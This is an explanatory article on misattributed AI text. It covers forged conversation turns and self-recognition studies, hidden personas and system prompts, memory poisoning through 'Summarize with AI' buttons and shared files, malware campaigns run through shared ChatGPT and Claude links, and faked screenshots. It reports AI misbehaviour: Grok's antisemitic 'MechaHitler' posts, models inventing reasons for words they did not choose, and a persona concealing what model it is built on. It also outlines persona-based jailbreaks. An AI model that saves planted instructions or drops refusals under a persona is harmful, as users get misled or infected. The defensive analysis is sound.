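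Judging a single text is much closer to what happens with a forged turn, where the model sees one earlier reply under its own label and has no genuine reply to compare it with. But St. Amand and colleagues had each model judge text from a separate session, so the test leaves out clues such as a contradiction with the rest of the conversation.

Training can improve a model's ability to recognize its own text, but it can also lead the model to claim another model's text. With a small amount of additional training, the team got GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to claim text by Alibaba's Qwen as its own. When it later judged other models' answers, it ranked Qwen's an average of 1.14 places higher than it had before the training.

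All these measurements lag behind the products people use. Wang and colleagues' preference test required models that still accepted prefills, which excludes the newer Claude models. Their study came out in June 2026, the same month Anthropic published its report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. St. Amand and colleagues published their work in August, but the newest Claude model they tested was Sonnet 4.5, which Wang and colleagues had also tested. Later models may well do better, especially if their developers train them for it.

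### Signals inside the model

Some models react to their own text even when nobody asks about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain a model is about its next token. They used entropy, which is calculated from the probability *p*(*v*) of every token *v* that could come next:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and grows as more tokens become plausible. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, was nearly certain when continuing its own chat replies, with a median entropy of 0.02. On ordinary web text, its median entropy was 1.74, about the same as for a choice among six equally likely tokens.

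Web text differs from chat replies in many ways, so the researchers also had five models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The effect was stronger in larger models and essentially absent in those with about 2 billion parameters. It was also absent in the version of Llama that had not yet been trained as a chatbot.

This reaction appears to be separate from a model's ability to report an insertion. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its answer for it with "Haggis is". They then asked it whether someone had prefilled its answer. On the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, Llama gave a probability of 56% to 99% that someone had.

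The researchers then left the answer unchanged and replaced Llama's internal record of the question with one from a prompt that specifically asked about haggis. The reported probability of a prefill fell below 1% on four topics and to 16% on the fifth. The opposite swap made Llama report that answers it had freely chosen were not its own. Llama seems to have compared the answer with what the question had led it to plan. The changes that reversed its judgment were outside the internal signals for surprise and entropy. These results come from an older model and very simple prompts.

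In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the model's internal pattern for "bread" while it read the sentence. This time, the model often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the forced reply did not have this effect.

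These experiments are good evidence that a model can use more than style to tell its own words from inserted ones. They also show that its account of its intentions can be wrong when someone tampers with its internal state, though an ordinary forger can't do that. Lindsey calls the introspective abilities in his experiments "highly unreliable." Both studies also used words that were clearly unlike what the model would have said. A forged sentence that fits the conversation would probably be much harder to detect.

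Ye and colleagues also found that style outweighed labels in tests beyond the gardening conversation. When they put real user messages under the label for tool results, a classifier reading the internal states of four open-weight models still gave the messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text. In another test, the classifier rated fabricated reasoning in a user's message as more like the model's reasoning than the genuine reasoning was (79% against 68%). When the team reworded the fabrications to remove the model's typical style but kept their arguments, the attack's success rate dropped from 61% to 10%.

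A forger who already controls the label can therefore gain even more by imitating the style.

### What a denial is worth

A model that disowns a message is mostly judging, from the transcript alone, whether it would have written that message. It may recognize that "bread" was a very unlikely answer. But if it could plausibly have recommended either of two books, the transcript can't show which one the software drew by chance. A model can also disown an unusual reply that it did produce.

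In the preference test, a denial from Opus 4.5 was strong evidence of an insertion because the model never denied writing its own text. Its claims of authorship were much weaker evidence. If half of all earlier turns are forged and Opus 4.5 detects 9% of them, its claim to have written a turn lowers the chance that the turn is forged only from 50% to 48%.

Forgeries are presumably much rarer than that in practice, which makes false denials a bigger problem. If a company checked 1,000 conversations, ten of which contained a forged turn, a model with a 9% detection rate would catch about one. If the model also disowned 0.2% of genuine turns, a rate that could easily go unnoticed in a test of several hundred questions, it would raise about two false alarms, and most of its denials would be wrong. Opus 4.6 rejected its own programming work, which suggests that false alarms can be far more common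 than 0.2%.

The model's answer also depends on how the question is worded, which the person asking controls. A user who wants a denial can warn the model about tampering and describe the signs to look for. A user who wants the model to accept a forged message can avoid mentioning tampering, or imitate the model's style in the forgery. A screenshot of a chatbot accepting or disowning an embarrassing remark therefore doesn't prove who wrote it.

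A denial is still a good reason to look at the provider's records, if they exist. For a low-risk product, a denial might also be enough reason to have the chatbot check an earlier promise against the shop's written policy before repeating it. That check would work even if the model couldn't tell who wrote the promise.

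## Personas, custom instructions and memories

Developers and users write standing instructions that shape many of a chatbot's replies without appearing in any of them, and outsiders sometimes manage to add their own. The chatbot may choose every word of an answer and still be following a decision someone else made weeks earlier. Nobody has forged or edited a message, so comparing the conversation with the company's records would show no discrepancies.

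### Four kinds of standing instruction

Developers put standing instructions in the system message, also called the system prompt. ChatGPT users can write similar instructions that apply to all their chats. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, users on the Free and Go plans can save up to 1,500 characters, and users on other plans up to 5,000.

The creator of a Character.AI character gives it a name, a greeting and a description of how it behaves. Custom GPTs, user-made versions of ChatGPT, work in much the same way, and OpenAI treats their creators as developers.

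Memories are short notes that an assistant saves in one conversation and uses in later ones. They may record that the user likes formal replies, who their main contacts are, or what they were working on last month.

| Instruction | Who writes it | Where it enters the context | How long it lasts | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer | Before the conversation | Until the developer changes it | The developer, unless they publish it |
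| Custom instructions | The user | Before every conversation | Until the user edits or deletes them | The user, in the settings |
| User-made character | Usually another user | Before each chat with that character | Until the creator changes it or the company removes it | The creator; others may see only the name, picture and greeting |
| Stored memory | The assistant, from text it has processed | Before or during later conversations | Until the user or the software deletes it | The user, if they look in the settings |

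A change to custom instructions immediately applies to all chats, including ongoing ones, while earlier versions stay in the chat history. Someone who checks the settings today may therefore not find the instruction that shaped an old answer.

### One question, four hidden reasons

Suppose a garden center sells raised beds and uses the system prompt to tell its website's chatbot to favor them. A customer asks whether to plant tomatoes in the ground or in a raised bed. The chatbot answers, "I'd go with a raised bed. The soil warms up sooner and drains better." Both reasons are sensible, and nothing in the answer suggests that the shop chose the recommendation.

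The customer assumes that the answer *y* to her question *x* is a sample from *P*(*y* | *x*), the model's usual answers to that question, but the software drew it from *P*(*y* | *s*, *x*), where *s* is the hidden instruction. In an invented example, the model recommends raised beds 55% of the time without the instruction and 98% of the time with it. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance of such an instruction, seeing the model recommend raised beds should raise her estimate only to 64%. To learn more, someone would have to ask the question many times with and without the instruction, which only the shop can remove.

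She could get the same answer from her own assistant. She may have written in her custom instructions a year ago that her soil is poor, and forgotten about it. She may be talking to Ivy, a gardener persona whose creator wrote her to strongly favor raised beds. Or a seller's website may have left a note in the assistant's memory.

OpenAI's Model Spec includes a more serious example. A developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. The approved reply is "No," followed by an argument. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction, but generally allows developers to give instructions like this.

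### What a persona changes

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) measured how much a persona could increase the toxicity of an early version of ChatGPT. The researchers used the system message to make it speak like each of 90 personas, such as the boxer Muhammad Ali. They then collected its remarks about 123 subjects, including groups defined by race or gender, and had it complete unfinished sentences. Some personas made its replies up to six times as toxic as they were by default.

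Toxicity rose sixfold at most, and the increase varied widely with the persona. It also depended strongly on the model's own opinion of the person. The toxic remarks therefore reflected ChatGPT's caricature of Ali more than anything he had said, and a reader could wrongly blame them on Ali or on ChatGPT without a persona.

The same year, in *Bias Runs Deep*, Shashank Gupta and colleagues gave models reasoning problems along with a persona defined by a trait such as race, religion or disability. GPT-3.5 showed bias under 80% of the personas and GPT-4 Turbo under 42%, usually by doing worse on the problems. The models rejected the same stereotypes when the researchers asked about them directly, so a user who tested for prejudice by asking a chatbot's views would probably have missed the bias.

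Later work has looked more at how personas affect compliance. In 2025 Zheng Zhang and colleagues used an automatic search to find persona descriptions that made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, and reported that the best ones cut refusals by 50% to 70% on several models. A determined attacker can achieve this, but a shop that just gives its chatbot a name, such as Ivy, has no reason to expect a similar drop in refusals.

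Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) found an internal pattern in three open-weight models that tracks how far a model has moved from its usual assistant character. When they kept the model from drifting too far, persona-based attacks worked less often. This is a promising defense for companies that host open-weight models, but the result also suggests that ordinary training holds the assistant character in place only loosely.

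### Characters based on real people

In October 2024 Drew Crecente learned from a Google alert that someone had made a Character.AI character with the name and yearbook photo of his daughter Jennifer, whom a former boyfriend had murdered in 2006. After the family complained, Character.AI removed the character and said it had broken the company's rules on impersonation. The app tells users that everything characters say is made up, but that warning didn't help Crecente, who wasn't a user and objected to the character existing at all.

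A persona's words can deceive readers when someone publishes them outside the app. In April 2023 the German magazine Die Aktuelle advertised a first interview with Michael Schumacher, the racing driver, who has stayed out of public view since a skiing accident in 2013. The answers came from Character.AI, which the magazine disclosed only in the article itself. The publisher apologized to the family and fired the editor.

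The person who wrote the description, the model and the user can all help write a line from such a character, but the person the character is named after does not. On Character.AI, users could also edit the replies.

### Grok's posts in July 2025

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI apologized and blamed the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The company said an outdated instruction had accidentally been included in the prompt and led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones. The prompt also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect statements. A few days earlier, Musk had put more of the blame on users, saying Grok was too eager to please and too easy to manipulate.

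Both explanations can be true. Users wrote the posts that Grok mirrored, and some of them set out to provoke it. In one widely reported exchange, a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with an offensive account, and Grok named Hitler. The question was leading, but the user didn't supply the name, unlike Tay's users, who dictated whole posts. xAI gave Grok the instruction to match such users' tone, and users couldn't add or remove it.

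xAI blamed the prompt "rather than the underlying language model," in The Decoder's summary. This excuses less than it seems to, because xAI was responsible for both. An instruction to match people's tone and be politically incorrect is also still a long way from praise for Hitler, and a well-trained model should have stopped well short of it. The Decoder adds another reason for doubt. The written reasoning of Grok 4, a newer model, showed it looking up Musk's own posts on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and xAI said it would correct this in the model itself.

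xAI removed the faulty instructions. The revised prompt still encourages Grok to make politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated. It also lets Grok ignore a user's demand for a particular format or partisan answer to a subjective political question, which should make it harder for users to dictate the opinions it states. xAI discloses little about Grok's training, but it publishes these prompts, so outsiders can read Grok's standing instructions.

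### Memories planted by someone else

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary businesses have started trying to get themselves into the memories of people's AI assistants. A website offers a button labeled "Summarize with AI," which opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction as a memory, the visitor gets a useful summary and may never notice what was saved. Weeks later, the visitor asks which supplier to use. The software adds the memory to the context, and the assistant recommends the company.

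A company writes an advertisement, the assistant saves it as the user's own preference, and the user later reads it as the assistant's advice. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider based on such a recommendation, having long forgotten the click on a blog post that led to it.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were all real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. The most aggressive requests were to save an entire sales pitch. Free software makes the buttons easy to add, and its makers advertise it as a way to get a website cited in future AI answers.

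Microsoft counted attempts, but it doesn't report how often an assistant saved the note or whether anyone received a different recommendation as a result. Success varied between products and over time, and in several cases the company could no longer reproduce behavior that people had reported earlier. The real number of attempts is probably much higher, because the count covers only links that appeared in emails, while the buttons are on web pages.

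An attacker can also use a document to plant a memory after a delay. Microsoft (2026) described in June how a user might open a shared file containing hidden instructions, which the assistant does not act on at first. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves the attacker's text to its memory. From then on, the attacker receives every change to the user's schedule. The scenario is hypothetical, but Microsoft based the article on cases from three security researchers, the first of them Johann Rehberger. The delay makes the attack hard to investigate because the user has no reason to connect the file with the later conversation.

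### What the published rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. Root-level rules come only from the document itself, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system messages come next, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions and finally guidelines, which the model can set aside when the context suggests it. These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI reorganized the document a year later, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions, says the ranking is fundamentally unchanged (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

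Under these rules, a user who asks for a realistic pirate also implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. A developer can have the model hide what it is built on. In OpenAI's example, a company doesn't want customers to know that its bot, Fred, is built on GPT-4. When a user asks, Fred replies that it isn't sure. OpenAI counts this as correct behavior, so a persona's statements about its own origins are poor evidence. Developers and users can also explicitly override the rule against lying, though OpenAI warns that using the resulting output to mislead people may break its usage policies.

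No persona can unlock sexual content involving minors or help with building weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI also lists role-play among the tricks that should not change how the model interprets higher-ranking rules. The model has to leave the role, or at least refuse within it, when playing along would break a root-level rule. Even OpenAI's own system messages cannot unlock prohibited content, as another example shows with a message announcing a special "safety testing mode". A model that reliably followed a root-level rule against hateful content would not have praised Hitler because of an outdated line in its prompt.

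Companion characters raise a different problem, because they can do harm without producing any prohibited content. By default, OpenAI's models should not escalate emotional closeness unprompted. In August 2026 OpenAI also clarified its principles on how models should relate to teenagers.

OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT than about products that other companies build with its models. In ChatGPT, personalization must never override anything ranked above a guideline, and other people's customizations should not introduce biases that keep users from forming informed opinions. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. It trusts that developers who impose overly restrictive rules will lose out to competitors. Competition is a weak safeguard against hidden instructions, because customers can't leave over a rule they don't know about.

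Anthropic's counterpart is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision has widened the gap. The difference should matter most for personas that neither company foresaw. A developer can check ranked rules to see roughly what a persona may do, but the rules may not cover every case. A character-based approach depends on the model keeping its values in any role, and the persona experiments give some reason to doubt that models do this reliably.

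Both documents describe intended behavior. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI's new version keeps the caveat that its models fall short of this behavior.

### Making instructions visible without banning them

Most standing instructions are harmless, and people have good reasons to want them. A language learner may want a patient waiter to practice ordering with, and a novelist needs a villain who stays in character. Someone with a nut allergy shouldn't have to mention it every time they ask for a recipe. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape," and custom instructions are one of the few ways an ordinary user can shape it. A person who writes a persona for private use also knows it is there, so limits are easier to justify when one person writes the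 instruction and another reads the answer.

A visible label would help in those cases. The garden center's chatbot could have a label stating that the shop has influenced its recommendations. A character with a famous name could have one stating that a user wrote it and that the real person had no part in it. The label needn't reveal the whole instruction, which might contain business secrets, but it must be specific. Nearly every business customizes its chatbot, so a label that read only "customized assistant" would soon appear everywhere, and customers would learn nothing from it about raised beds.

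Users need to be able to check a list of what an assistant has remembered. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, they can view saved memories, delete individual ones or turn the feature off, and Microsoft advises deleting any they don't remember creating. Few people are likely to do this regularly, and a note praising a well-known company may not look out of place. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but checking the list is safer because the explanation may be misleading. Models can invent reasons for choices they never made, as Claude did when researchers forged its advice about a lawn.

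If the assistant asked for confirmation before saving a memory, a visitor who clicked the summary button wanting only a summary would see a question about trusting the company in future, and could say no. But users who are asked about every small note will learn to click yes. OpenAI gives the same warning about assistants that seek approval for trivial actions. A sensible product would save a nut allergy without asking if the user had typed it, but would ask first if the text came from a link or a document.

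To show users where a memory came from, the software has to record its source, which Microsoft lists among its design principles. Copilot already filters out hidden instructions before it saves anything and logs each change to a memory for an organization's security staff. Microsoft aims to trace a memory from its source document to the replies it later influenced. People at home have no security staff to read these logs, so they would gain more from seeing the source beside each memory in the list.

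OpenAI's latest guidance partly works against this kind of visibility. Its October revision has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralizing or revealing private information, and should do so silently or naturally where possible. The assistant can silently leave nuts out of a recipe, but when it recommends a supplier because of a saved note, it should mention the note so that the user can say they never asked for it.

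## Shared conversation links

ChatGPT and Claude users can publish a conversation at an address on the AI company's own site. OpenAI presents shared links as a replacement for the "burdensome" practice of sending screenshots, which are easier to fake. But the person sharing decides what the conversation contains, and visitors may not realize that a stranger published it. Since late 2025, criminals have used these pages to spread malware.

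### What the page shows

OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a link from a personal account opens a snapshot, meaning the conversation as it stood when the user created or last updated the link. Anyone with the link can open it. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* describes a similar snapshot for Claude, but the two products differ in what they include:

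| | ChatGPT link from a personal account | Public Claude link |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Everything up to that point, or a single reply | Everything up to that point |
| Files the user attached | May appear | Left out |
| Name of the person sharing | Hidden by default | Visible in the attacks that security companies documented in 2026 |
| Continuing the chat | Viewers can continue in a private copy | Viewers can only read |

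A ChatGPT user who shares a single reply leaves out the request that produced it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*, such a link is "scoped to that response rather than the full conversation." Viewers also can't see the user's custom instructions, according to OpenAI's guide to that feature. Viewers of a shared Claude chat can't see the raw data the model retrieved through connected tools, according to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*.

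There are good reasons for these omissions. Custom instructions may mention an illness, and an attached file may be somebody's employment contract.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *How to Update a Shared Link* said that users could also change the title of a shared conversation and choose whether to show their name. A visitor may therefore read a title that neither OpenAI nor the model wrote.

### A real answer to an unseen request

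Suppose a debating club asks ChatGPT for the most persuasive case against ever watering tomatoes, and a member shares only the reply. Visitors to the shared page will get the wrong idea about the gardening advice ChatGPT normally gives, even though ChatGPT wrote the reply and OpenAI's page reproduces it accurately.

A link to the whole conversation would show whether the user had asked for the text, unless the request was in their custom instructions. On Claude, the user could also put the request in an attached file, which the public page leaves out. A shared page is therefore good evidence that the model produced the text, but much weaker evidence of whether the user told it what to write.

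Users can also share chats in which the model repeats text they dictated. Moonlock, a Mac security company, describes a test of this in *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026). Its testers gave Claude the text of a malicious installation guide and asked Claude to repeat it word for word. Claude complied and added a scam warning at the end, but the testers could still publish the chat.

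The criminals behind the original guide had avoided the warning. Moonlock thinks they asked Claude to remember the guide and repeat it whenever someone typed its title. If Claude had kept that request from an earlier chat, visitors would have seen only a short title and a set of instructions.

### Late 2025: a guide to installing Atlas

When OpenAI released a web browser called Atlas, criminals bought Google ads aimed at people searching for it. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) reports that the ad had the title of a Mac download page and led to a shared chat on the real chatgpt.com. The chat was formatted as a short installation guide, with instructions to open Terminal, the Mac program for typed commands, and paste in a line of code.

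That line installed AMOS, a program that steals passwords, documents and data from cryptocurrency wallets. It also left a backdoor that let the attackers control the computer. Security researchers call this kind of trick ClickFix. It gets around many defenses because victims run the command themselves.

The attackers had used carefully written prompts to get the guide from ChatGPT, then cleaned up the dialogue before it. Kaspersky doesn't explain how they did this. Today, a link to a single reply would have much the same effect.

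Visitors trusted the ad, OpenAI's address and the familiar layout. The page had a notice above the chat: "This is a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous." The notice was accurate, but readers would recognize it as a warning only if they knew that an anonymous user can get ChatGPT to write almost anything. Someone looking for an OpenAI product could easily take ChatGPT's name as a sign that the page was genuine. Checking the domain made the page more convincing, because the domain did belong to OpenAI.

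In December, the security company Huntress investigated a similar infection that began with a search for how to clear disk space on a Mac. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes two malicious guides near the top of the results, one in a shared ChatGPT conversation and the other in a Grok conversation. The victim followed the ChatGPT guide. People often paste commands from Apple's support forums or from chatbots, so pasting this one didn't feel reckless. The Mac's built-in check on downloaded apps doesn't inspect commands typed into Terminal, so the computer gave no warning.

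Huntress blames manipulated search rankings for the guides' placement, but also says they appeared above the ordinary results, where ads usually go. The difference matters for prevention. In 2025 OpenAI removed an option that let users make shared chats discoverable through search engines because, according to its statement in Search Engine Land, people were accidentally exposing private conversations. Anthropic now asks search engines not to list any shared chat. These steps can keep a malicious chat out of the ordinary results, but they don't stop anyone from buying an ad for it.

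### 2026: guides shared by "Apple Support"

The next large campaign imitated installation guides for Claude. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* follows it through six waves between April 8 and June 14, 2026. In the first four, Google ads led to fake download pages on GitLab Pages, a free web host. The attackers began using shared Claude chats in the fifth wave, on May 6, and used only shared chats in the sixth.

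Trend Micro reports 106 malicious hostnames. A hostname identifies a site, and every shared Claude chat is on the same one, claude.ai, so 106 hostnames would not mean 106 shared chats. The report places 92 of the hostnames on GitLab Pages and doesn't account for the rest. It separately counts at least 45 shared chats in the fifth wave and at least 61 in the sixth. Those also add up to 106, so the company may have confused the two totals.

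The number of people harmed is also uncertain. Trend Micro reports more than 2,000 victims, but its figures for the six waves measure traffic, 2,530 hits in total. Shared chats account for 626 of these, or about a quarter. Trend Micro doesn't say how many visitors ran the command.

Visitors to the shared chats saw three familiar names they might trust: Google, Claude and Apple. Many of the guides appeared to come from Apple's support staff. Zscaler's *ClaudeFix*, about a week of attacks in mid-June, concludes that the attackers had probably just entered "Apple Support" as their display name on Claude. Moonlock had tried this in May, and Claude accepted the name without an identity check.

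Anthropic's notice made the deception worse. In Huntress' *Fake Claude Install Guide Leads to MacSync Stealer and RAT*, a report on a July infection, the line above the chat reads "This is a copy of a chat between Claude and Apple Support." Anthropic presumably meant the notice to show that the page came from a user, but it displayed the attacker's chosen name as if someone had verified it. OpenAI's notice used "anonymous" in place of a name, which was less misleading.

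Checking the domain didn't help here either, because the address had no misspellings and the browser correctly confirmed that the page came from claude.ai. Trend Micro now advises people to be careful even with claude.ai links, and to download software by going directly to the maker's official page.

After Trend Micro contacted Anthropic, the company banned the accounts responsible and disabled the malicious chats. It was also working on further protections, which the report doesn't describe. Zscaler notified Anthropic too, and the chats Zscaler had found were offline by the time it published its findings. But taking down the earlier chats didn't stop the attacks, since the victim in the July case reached a new "Apple Support" chat through a Google ad. Opening another account and sharing the same guide again takes little effort.

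### May 2026: a fake outage on the real ChatGPT site

On May 29, the company Push Security described a version without any visible conversation. Maharaj (2026), in *LLMShare*, explains that the attacker used ChatGPT's ability to display web pages from code. Visitors saw what looked like an official message from OpenAI, which said that the website was temporarily unavailable because of high traffic and offered them the desktop app instead. The download button took them to an imitation of OpenAI's download page on another site, where the "app" was malicious. (LLMShare is Push Security's name for the general technique, which also covers the fake Claude guides.)

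Many of the victims had searched for "chatgpt" or a misspelling of it, then clicked on an ad. An outage notice on ChatGPT's own site is plausible, and nobody asked them to paste a strange command. The only visible clues that a user had made the page were two buttons at the top, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT." A programmer might understand what they implied, but most people probably wouldn't.

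The first address was again genuine. The fake download page was not on OpenAI's site, so checking the second address would have helped, but visitors had just come from a page they trusted. The second site also showed automated scanners a harmless page about an unrelated technology company, which made it harder for security companies to detect.

Maharaj doesn't report any response from OpenAI. The company's help page still advises users to check that a shared link is on the chatgpt.com domain and comes from a trusted sender. The fake outage notice would pass the first check, and a visitor who reaches it through an ad doesn't know who sent the link.

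Criminals have kept using pages of this kind. In July, an ad on Bing led people to a fake Claude download page hosted on claude.ai. The page was an artifact, a small document or program that Claude generates and a user can publish. *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* (TechRadar, 2026) reports infections at at least 29 organizations in two days. Anthropic removed the page on July 22, after more than 7,100 views, according to IT Security Guru (2026).

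Attackers targeted ChatGPT again in October. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a custom GPT that posed as a new official model called "Plus 5.6." It sent people to a fake security check with instructions to run a Windows command that could install malware.

### Clearer notices and separate addresses

OpenAI and Anthropic put notices on shared content, but people can overlook or misunderstand them. In February, AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware* criticized the notice on Claude artifacts for its tiny print. On a phone, the notice didn't appear.

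A better notice would say that a user published the page and that the company hasn't checked it. It would stay on the screen as the visitor scrolls and leave out any name the company hasn't verified. This would inconvenience honest users very little, although a teacher who shares a good explanation might dislike the slight suggestion that something is wrong with it. People who want credit for a shared chat would also have to verify their names.

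Even a clear notice will not stop everyone. TechRadar writes that Anthropic had added a disclaimer to every artifact before the July attack. The disclaimer may have protected some visitors, but there is no count of those who read it and left.

OpenAI still hosts shared chats on chatgpt.com, and Anthropic still hosts them on claude.ai. AdGuard blames Anthropic for letting strangers' pages benefit from people's trust in claude.ai. Moving user content to a separate domain would help people who check only the address.

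The new domain would need a clearly different name. By February 13, AdGuard had found the same attack on the part of Evernote's site for shared notes. That address began with "share" but still contained Evernote's name, so a visitor had little reason to be suspicious. An unfamiliar name would make the distinction clearer but also make legitimate links look like phishing. A user who sends a chat to a client might have to explain that the address belongs to OpenAI.

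A separate domain also helps protect viewers' accounts, because browsers normally prevent one site from reading a visitor's data on another. *ChatGPT* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a flaw that let a specially prepared shared chat run code inside the viewer's ChatGPT account. Mukul Goyal, a security researcher at Parameter Labs, showed that the code could list recent conversations and send part of a private one to an outside server. The victim only had to open the link while logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaw on October 26. If OpenAI had displayed shared chats on a site where nobody logs in, the code would have had no account to read.

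### Limiting what a page can do

The strictest remedy for fake outage notices would be to stop displaying user-made web pages and show only their code. But people share working quizzes, loan calculators and games they have built with a chatbot, and most recipients couldn't use the code. Both companies still display such pages. The flaw Goyal found depended on a user-made page in a shared ChatGPT conversation.

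A less drastic option is to show visitors where an off-site link goes before letting them follow it. The May outage page contained no malware, so it would have failed without a working download button. The extra click would be a small nuisance for honest users on pages with many links to sources. A permanent border labeling the page as someone's project would also help, since it would make a fake system message less convincing.

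Requiring people to share the complete conversation would make it harder to hide a leading request. Public Claude links and ordinary ChatGPT links already include every earlier message, but ChatGPT also has an option to share one reply without them. Requiring the full conversation could seriously harm privacy, for example when someone wants to share one useful paragraph from a long chat about a divorce. Anthropic also warns that if Claude has used a person's connected financial accounts, anyone with the share link can see the figures mentioned in the chat.

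OpenAI could keep the single-reply option but label the reply as part of a longer conversation. It could also note when custom instructions were active, without revealing them. These labels would be most useful to a journalist or an employer trying to judge what a chatbot's remark means. They would probably help malware victims less, because those users want to install an app and have little reason to study how the guide was produced.

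### Finding malicious pages

Companies can scan a conversation when a user tries to share it. Trend Micro recommends that Anthropic look for commands and download instructions in shared chats, especially those promoted with ads. In Moonlock's test, Claude recognized the scam and wrote a warning, but the sharing feature still let the user share the conversation. Anthropic could at least have held that page for review.

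A filter that blocked every command would also block a lot of legitimate help, because programmers share commands all the time. AdGuard points out that the official instructions for Homebrew, a popular tool for installing Mac software, also involve downloading a script and running it immediately. They are almost identical in form to the malicious instructions.

Advertising is a better warning sign. When someone clicks on a Google ad, Google adds a tracking code to the address, as Huntress explains. These codes appeared in the links to the malicious Claude chats, so Anthropic could have identified visitors who came from an ad. OpenAI and Anthropic could show all visitors from ads a full-page warning. Hardly anyone pays to advertise a legitimate chat, and people who share one by email or in a forum wouldn't notice the change.

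Google could also refuse ads that lead to shared conversations. Trend Micro suggests a milder step, which is to check advertisers more strictly. Criminals would then have to attract visitors in other ways, such as manipulating search rankings or posting links on forums, which usually takes more work.

Reporting tools help only after someone recognizes the danger. OpenAI has a "Report conversation" option for shared chats, and according to its June FAQ, people could use it without signing in. AdGuard reported a malicious Claude artifact in February, and Anthropic took 16 hours to remove it. The page had about 10,000 visits when AdGuard started monitoring it and roughly 21,000 when it came down. A second page was still online when AdGuard published its account. Automatic removal after the first few reports would be faster, but it would let anyone who disliked an honest user's page get it taken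 down.

### Restricting who can open a link

Many workplace accounts can't create public links to conversations. ChatGPT's business and education plans limit shared links to members of the same organization. Claude's Team and Enterprise plans do the same by default, but an administrator can allow staff to invite specific outsiders by email.

These limits get in the way of ordinary work. If a company sends an outside contractor a link to a ChatGPT conversation from its workspace, the contractor will get an error message. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)*, employees can't share a chat that contains an image, even with colleagues. They also have to be careful about what they write after sharing a chat, because OpenAI's general help page says that workspace links can include later messages, although the enterprise FAQ says that later messages are not added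 automatically.

Anthropic has also made email invitations the default way to share a Claude chat on personal plans. *Share a chat with specific people* explains that each invitation works only for the address that received it. Recipients need at least a free account, and they can't copy or continue the chat. Anthropic also limits how many people a user can invite in a day, which is inconvenient for someone with a large class or reading group but makes the feature less useful for mass mailings. The invitation email includes the sender's name, so an account called "Apple Support" could still confuse recipients.

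These restrictions mainly protect the person sharing. A criminal can open a personal account and choose a public link instead of the default. An employee whose own chats stay inside the company can still click on an ad and open that link. OpenAI says a workspace's settings determine whether its members can open links from personal accounts. Blocking these links may prevent some attacks, but it also stops staff from opening a useful chat from a customer.

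## Fabricated screenshots and people posing as AI

Unlike a criminal who misuses a shared link, someone who fakes a screenshot doesn't need an account with the AI company, or even a model. The company can take down a shared page, but to refute a fake screenshot it has to show that the conversation never happened. On Moltbook, a social network for AI programs that became famous in early 2026, people could also post under the programs' names, and many readers took the most dramatic posts for the programs' own ideas.

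### Why a picture of a chat proves little

A browser downloads a copy of each web page, and the user can change that copy with tools that browsers include for programmers. If someone rewrites a chatbot's answer this way and takes a screenshot, the picture has the right logo, typeface and web address. An expert will find no signs of image editing, because the person changed the text before taking the screenshot.

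People can also edit the screenshot itself or build an imitation of a chat window. This may leave traces, such as uneven spacing, but social networks often compress uploaded images, which can blur those traces.

Cropping takes the least effort. If a user asks for a villain's speech and cuts the request out of the picture, the model did write every word that remains. Cropping also makes it harder to find where an image came from. After the source code of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code leaked in spring 2026, a fake company statement, shared as an image, falsely called the leak an April Fools' prank. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) used a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, and found a version with four more lines of text.

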